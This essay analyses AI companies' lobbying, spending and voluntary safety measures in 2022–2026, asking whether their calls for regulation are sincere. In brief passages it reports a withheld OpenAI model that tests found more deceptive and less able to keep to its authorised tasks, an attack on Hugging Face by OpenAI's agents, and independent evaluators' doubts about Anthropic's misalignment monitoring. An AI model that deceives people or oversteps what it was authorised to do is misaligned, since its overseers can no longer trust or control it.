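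Anthropic's finances support the interest clock less than they might seem to. Fortune reported in November that the company's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, when it reached 17 billion dollars. Revenue therefore rose by nearly 7 billion dollars in the second quarter and a little over 5 billion in the third. Amodei's June essay came in the quarter of faster growth. His managers would have seen the slowdown by September, so it could help explain why he asked for more, although investors learned of it only from the filing of 2 November.

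In its October filing, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's new code in September. That figure would appeal to investors, and it also supports Amodei's claim that AI was beginning to build its successors.

Critics give opposite commercial reasons for the timing of Anthropic's request. Karpf cites the company's lead, its planned sale of shares to the public and its two profitable quarters. Others find it suspicious that the company asked while cheap rivals were catching up. If both a lead and a threat count as convenient, a request would look self-interested in almost any month. If convenient events occur at random, twice a month on average, the chance that at least one falls in the month before any given request is about 86 percent, so finding one is almost no evidence of motive. The same calculation applies to alarming events, which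 were also frequent in 2026.

The planned share sales are a better comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic behaved differently. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's own sale. No safety law would make up for what a delay costs a company, so delaying is some evidence of sincerity. But OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic, which may have given it other reasons to wait.

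## What AI companies did: lobbying, costs and spending

In September 2022, eight months before Sam Altman asked the Senate to license AI, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper asking them to regulate its products less strictly. A company gives up little by publicly asking for regulation. Its position on an actual bill, and the costs it accepts when no law requires them, are better evidence of what it wants.

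The companies took sides on four measures. Three had a size threshold, usually a number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Measure | Whom it covered | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Elon Musk for; Anthropic mildly favourable after amendments |
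| California's SB 53, law since 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic for; several trade groups against; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count instead |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, dropped in 2025 | State laws on AI, whatever the size of the company | Anthropic against; OpenAI, Google and Meta sought federal limits on state laws |

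### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" systems. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In them, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had argued that the duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models.

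OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave makers of powerful general models fewer duties. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

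The documents are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid the cost of regulation in 2022. They are weaker evidence about Altman's sincerity in 2023, because ChatGPT came out in between and showed how quickly the technology was spreading. But in the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a remark he soon withdrew.

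OpenAI's lobbying doesn't fit the idea that it wanted a barrier to entry. It asked for the removal of strict duties on every maker of general-purpose models, though those duties would have burdened small rivals more than a company backed by Microsoft.

### SB 1047 and the start-ups it exempted

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and take steps to limit those risks. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the copy of the bill in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covers a model only if it meets both a computing threshold and a cost threshold. KQED reported that no existing model had reached the cost threshold of $100 million. According to Inside Global Tech, a company that adapted another developer's covered model came under the bill only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations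 costing more than $10 million.

Even so, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and trade groups for Google and Meta argued that the bill would stifle early-stage companies, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Hardly any start-up could have spent enough to come under the bill. Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly if Meta had stopped giving away its models for fear of liability, but that is a narrower objection than the one the lobbyists made. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener themselves, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI, according to ThePrint.

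OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI, and that differing state laws would be confusing. But *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described the bill as in effect a national standard in the absence of a federal law. The bill would have bound OpenAI's main American rivals too, which a company should want if competition makes it harder to act safely. It was also milder than the licence Altman had requested. OpenAI's opposition is therefore moderate evidence against the safety explanation in its case. The opposition fits the protection explanation, because a rule that binds only large developers raises their costs and spares their small competitors.

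Musk called his support for the bill a "tough call". He had warned about AI for years, but his company xAI was then behind OpenAI and would have gained from a rule that slowed the leaders, so his support fits the safety and power explanations equally well.

### Anthropic's two letters

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told a California Assembly committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written. It wanted the state to require every large developer to publish a safety plan, but not to decide what the plan contained. The state could punish a company before any harm occurred if the company published no plan, did not carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a company with a poor plan would be more likely to be liable. Anthropic also asked lawmakers to:

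- Abolish the proposed agency for the most advanced models.
- Let officials raise the bill's size threshold.
- Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours.
- Remove a section on uniform prices for computing power and AI models.

Most of these changes would have made the law cheaper for Anthropic. Removing the section on prices had little to do with safety, and that section might have helped small developers who pay more for computing than large ones. Anthropic defended the other changes by saying that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so officials might make companies adopt bad ones.

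Its acceptance of liability is hard to interpret. Accepting liability for a catastrophe would be a real risk for a company that believed its own warnings, but one that privately thought a catastrophe was impossible would expect to pay nothing.

Lawmakers adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) describes Anthropic as a cautious supporter, while Brice notes that the company explicitly neither supported nor opposed the final bill. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

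Amodei also wrote in his letter (Anthropic, 2024) that stricter, more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were clearer, and gave aerospace as an industry where such rules work. In June 2026, 22 months later, he asked for compulsory tests and compared AI models with aeroplanes. Because he made the forecast before Anthropic was planning a share sale or had a lead to defend, it is moderate evidence that he did not invent the 2026 request to suit the company's finances, although a company can also use a forecast to build support for a rule that would profit it.

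### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to disclose their safety practices without telling them what those practices should be. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Companies that train equally large models but have less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a simpler report and reporting serious incidents. The law protects whistleblowers at both kinds of company.

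Lawmakers had weakened the bill before it reached the governor. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold.

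Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the law would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did, and that without it companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is the safety race argument. But a law that requires only what a company already does also costs that company almost nothing, and it may impose costs on a less careful rival. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, so Anthropic could not expect the law to burden its closest competitors much.

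The endorsement is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic did not want this law as a barrier to newcomers, because the law does not cover them. It is only weak evidence for the safety explanation, since the company gave up so little. Anthropic did ask for the law to require more detail about companies' tests and to include a way to update the rules as technology changes. It also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. Lowering the threshold would address more of the danger and would also bring more of Anthropic's competitors under the law.

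OpenAI instead asked Newsom, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both. Such a federal agreement can be voluntary, so under this proposal California might have accepted a promise in place of a legal duty. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had lobbied the European Commission to soften the code before committing to it.

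OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. The enacted text in AGORA lets federal rules on incident reporting substitute for California's, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

In the letter, OpenAI also asked California to exempt small developers, explaining that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and young companies often cannot (OpenAI, 2025). Zuckerberg had made the same point in 2018. A company that wanted to use state rules to keep newcomers out would not ask for this exemption, but OpenAI gave up nothing by asking, since SB 53 already spared most small developers.

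### Who should regulate, the states or Congress

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House put the ban in a large budget bill, and the Senate turned it into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay in June. He wanted a national law requiring AI companies to be open about their testing, with state laws in force until it passed.

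Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said that the leading state proposals included audits and criminal penalties. But Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute, another critic in the article, said national transparency rules, which were also Amodei's first choice, were "absolutely the way to go".

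Reason's charge has some merit. Many state laws concern ordinary uses of AI, and a small company that sells in fifty states may struggle to comply with fifty sets of rules, while Anthropic can afford the lawyers. But the article doesn't estimate the cost of complying with any of these laws, and the ban would have protected Anthropic from them too. Amodei still opposed it, siding against the administration, which is moderate evidence for the safety explanation. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

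The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) has criticised Amodei on different grounds. Its president, Rob Atkinson, disputed Amodei's renewed call for government intervention by arguing that the job losses he fears would be small. Atkinson argued that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal job turnover. His argument addresses only job losses, and it would count against government action on jobs even if Amodei were completely sincere.

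OpenAI, Meta and Google kept pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules after the ban failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so companies that want to be rid of them still need Congress or the courts, although Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban.

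In 2026 the dispute over preemption therefore turned to what a national law would contain. OpenAI's September request included independent assessments and alignment tests that a model must pass before release, neither of which SB 53 requires. A national law with those requirements would be stricter on OpenAI than California's law is. If OpenAI instead accepted a weak federal standard that preempted state laws, that would be strong evidence that it mainly wanted relief from state regulation.

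### Studies of the industry's influence

Two studies of how AI companies affect policy found more pressure for weak rules than for strict ones. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer lawmakers towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that officials need.

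The 17 experts worried mainly that influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on one goal. They were less concerned about barriers to entry, which is what most people mean when they accuse an AI company of capture. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some of those accusations are sincere, because they come from companies that would benefit if others believed them. But none of the experts came from the companies, and their impressions can't show how often influence changes a law.

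Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, bribery and exaggerating what AI can do, and two researchers labelled each article independently. They found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws. Companies or officials most often defended the conduct by saying that regulation stifles innovation, or by complaining of red tape.

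The list depends heavily on judgement. The two researchers chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the articles and had no mechanism in common for 35, although they later settled their differences by discussion. The results also depend on how they chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in 3 percent of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. The collection consisted of stories about capture, so it exaggerated how common lobbying is in the news, just as famous cases exaggerate how common capture is in history.

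Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They count an article about a company hyping its product as an instance of capture whether or not any rule changed, so such an instance would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The two studies are better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of whether capture occurred. They are consistent with Carpenter and Moss's view that industries now push for less regulation more often than for more, which makes the requests of 2026 unusual.

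### Costs accepted without a law

Howell (2026) says in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should find solutions themselves instead of leaving the problem to politicians. Two companies did some of this in the autumn of 2026.

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

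This delay is evidence for the safety explanation, because OpenAI would not recover its cost through any law. The evidence is only moderate, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. A second incident could have brought lawsuits and harsher laws. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

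In October Anthropic also gave access much like its own staff's to six employees of METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares these employees with the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI followed in November, giving access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
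|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR; less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can still do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. An examiner works for a government that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. No American law requires either company to keep its evaluators, and a company could choose friendlier ones next year.

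METR has not been especially friendly to Anthropic so far. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it published a review of the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so readers have to take part of its judgement on trust.

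Letting METR publish is moderate evidence for the safety explanation, because a company that wanted only to appear safe would have had reason to avoid such a critic. Anthropic had also asked governments to make its rivals admit evaluators, so it may have hoped that a law would offset its own burden. That explanation is weaker here, because OpenAI followed voluntarily within about a month.

### Political money

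Some of the people who asked for AI rules have also paid to prevent them. Birhane and colleagues report that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg have given tens of millions of dollars to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to promote "industry-friendly policies".

Andreessen Horowitz and Zuckerberg were consistent, since the firm and Meta had both fought SB 1047. Brockman's pledge is harder to reconcile with his public position, because in November 2026 he and Altman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face attack, and he gives as an individual. Still, the pledge is fairly strong evidence against the safety explanation for the period when he made it. The committee's spending on candidates who support limits would show whether his view has changed.

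Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The donation matches its public position, so the company wasn't merely asking for rules it expected never to get. But it doesn't show why Anthropic wants those rules, because a company seeking protection from competition would also pay to get them.

Birhane and colleagues report that Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. He also backed SB 1047 that year, and the administration he helped elect opposes a slowdown. A donor on that scale has many interests in government, so the gift is weak evidence about his view of AI rules.

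### Computing and new models

Citing Anthropic's securities filing, Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter pace of $17 billion in revenue, the company would need more than thirteen years to bring in that much.

Commitments of this size give Anthropic a strong reason to keep growing, but they don't rule out a slower pace of research. A slowdown that bound every company might even benefit Anthropic, which would spend less on training and face fewer new products from rivals. The commitments are therefore not strong evidence for any one explanation, but they make it unlikely that Anthropic would willingly accept a rule that cut its sales.

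Google's parent, Alphabet, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $535 billion. The four companies would spend about 80 percent more than in 2025. Spending totals change slowly, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the September call changed anyone's mind.

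New models are a more immediate sign. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. On 10 November, Musk predicted that his company's next major model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. The releases and the prediction all came within about eleven weeks of the day the companies' leaders endorsed a slower pace.

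The releases are evidence against any claim that the leaders were ready to slow down alone, but none of them had promised to. The releases fit all three explanations equally well, and the companies may have begun training the November models before the call.

Google DeepMind's conduct is harder to reconcile with the call. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chair, had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan, which aimed to slow recursive self-improvement. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named that process as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This is moderate evidence for the power explanation, since DeepMind was relying on the process that the plan would restrain. The evidence would be stronger if DeepMind had refused a rival's offer for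 both to stop at the same time.
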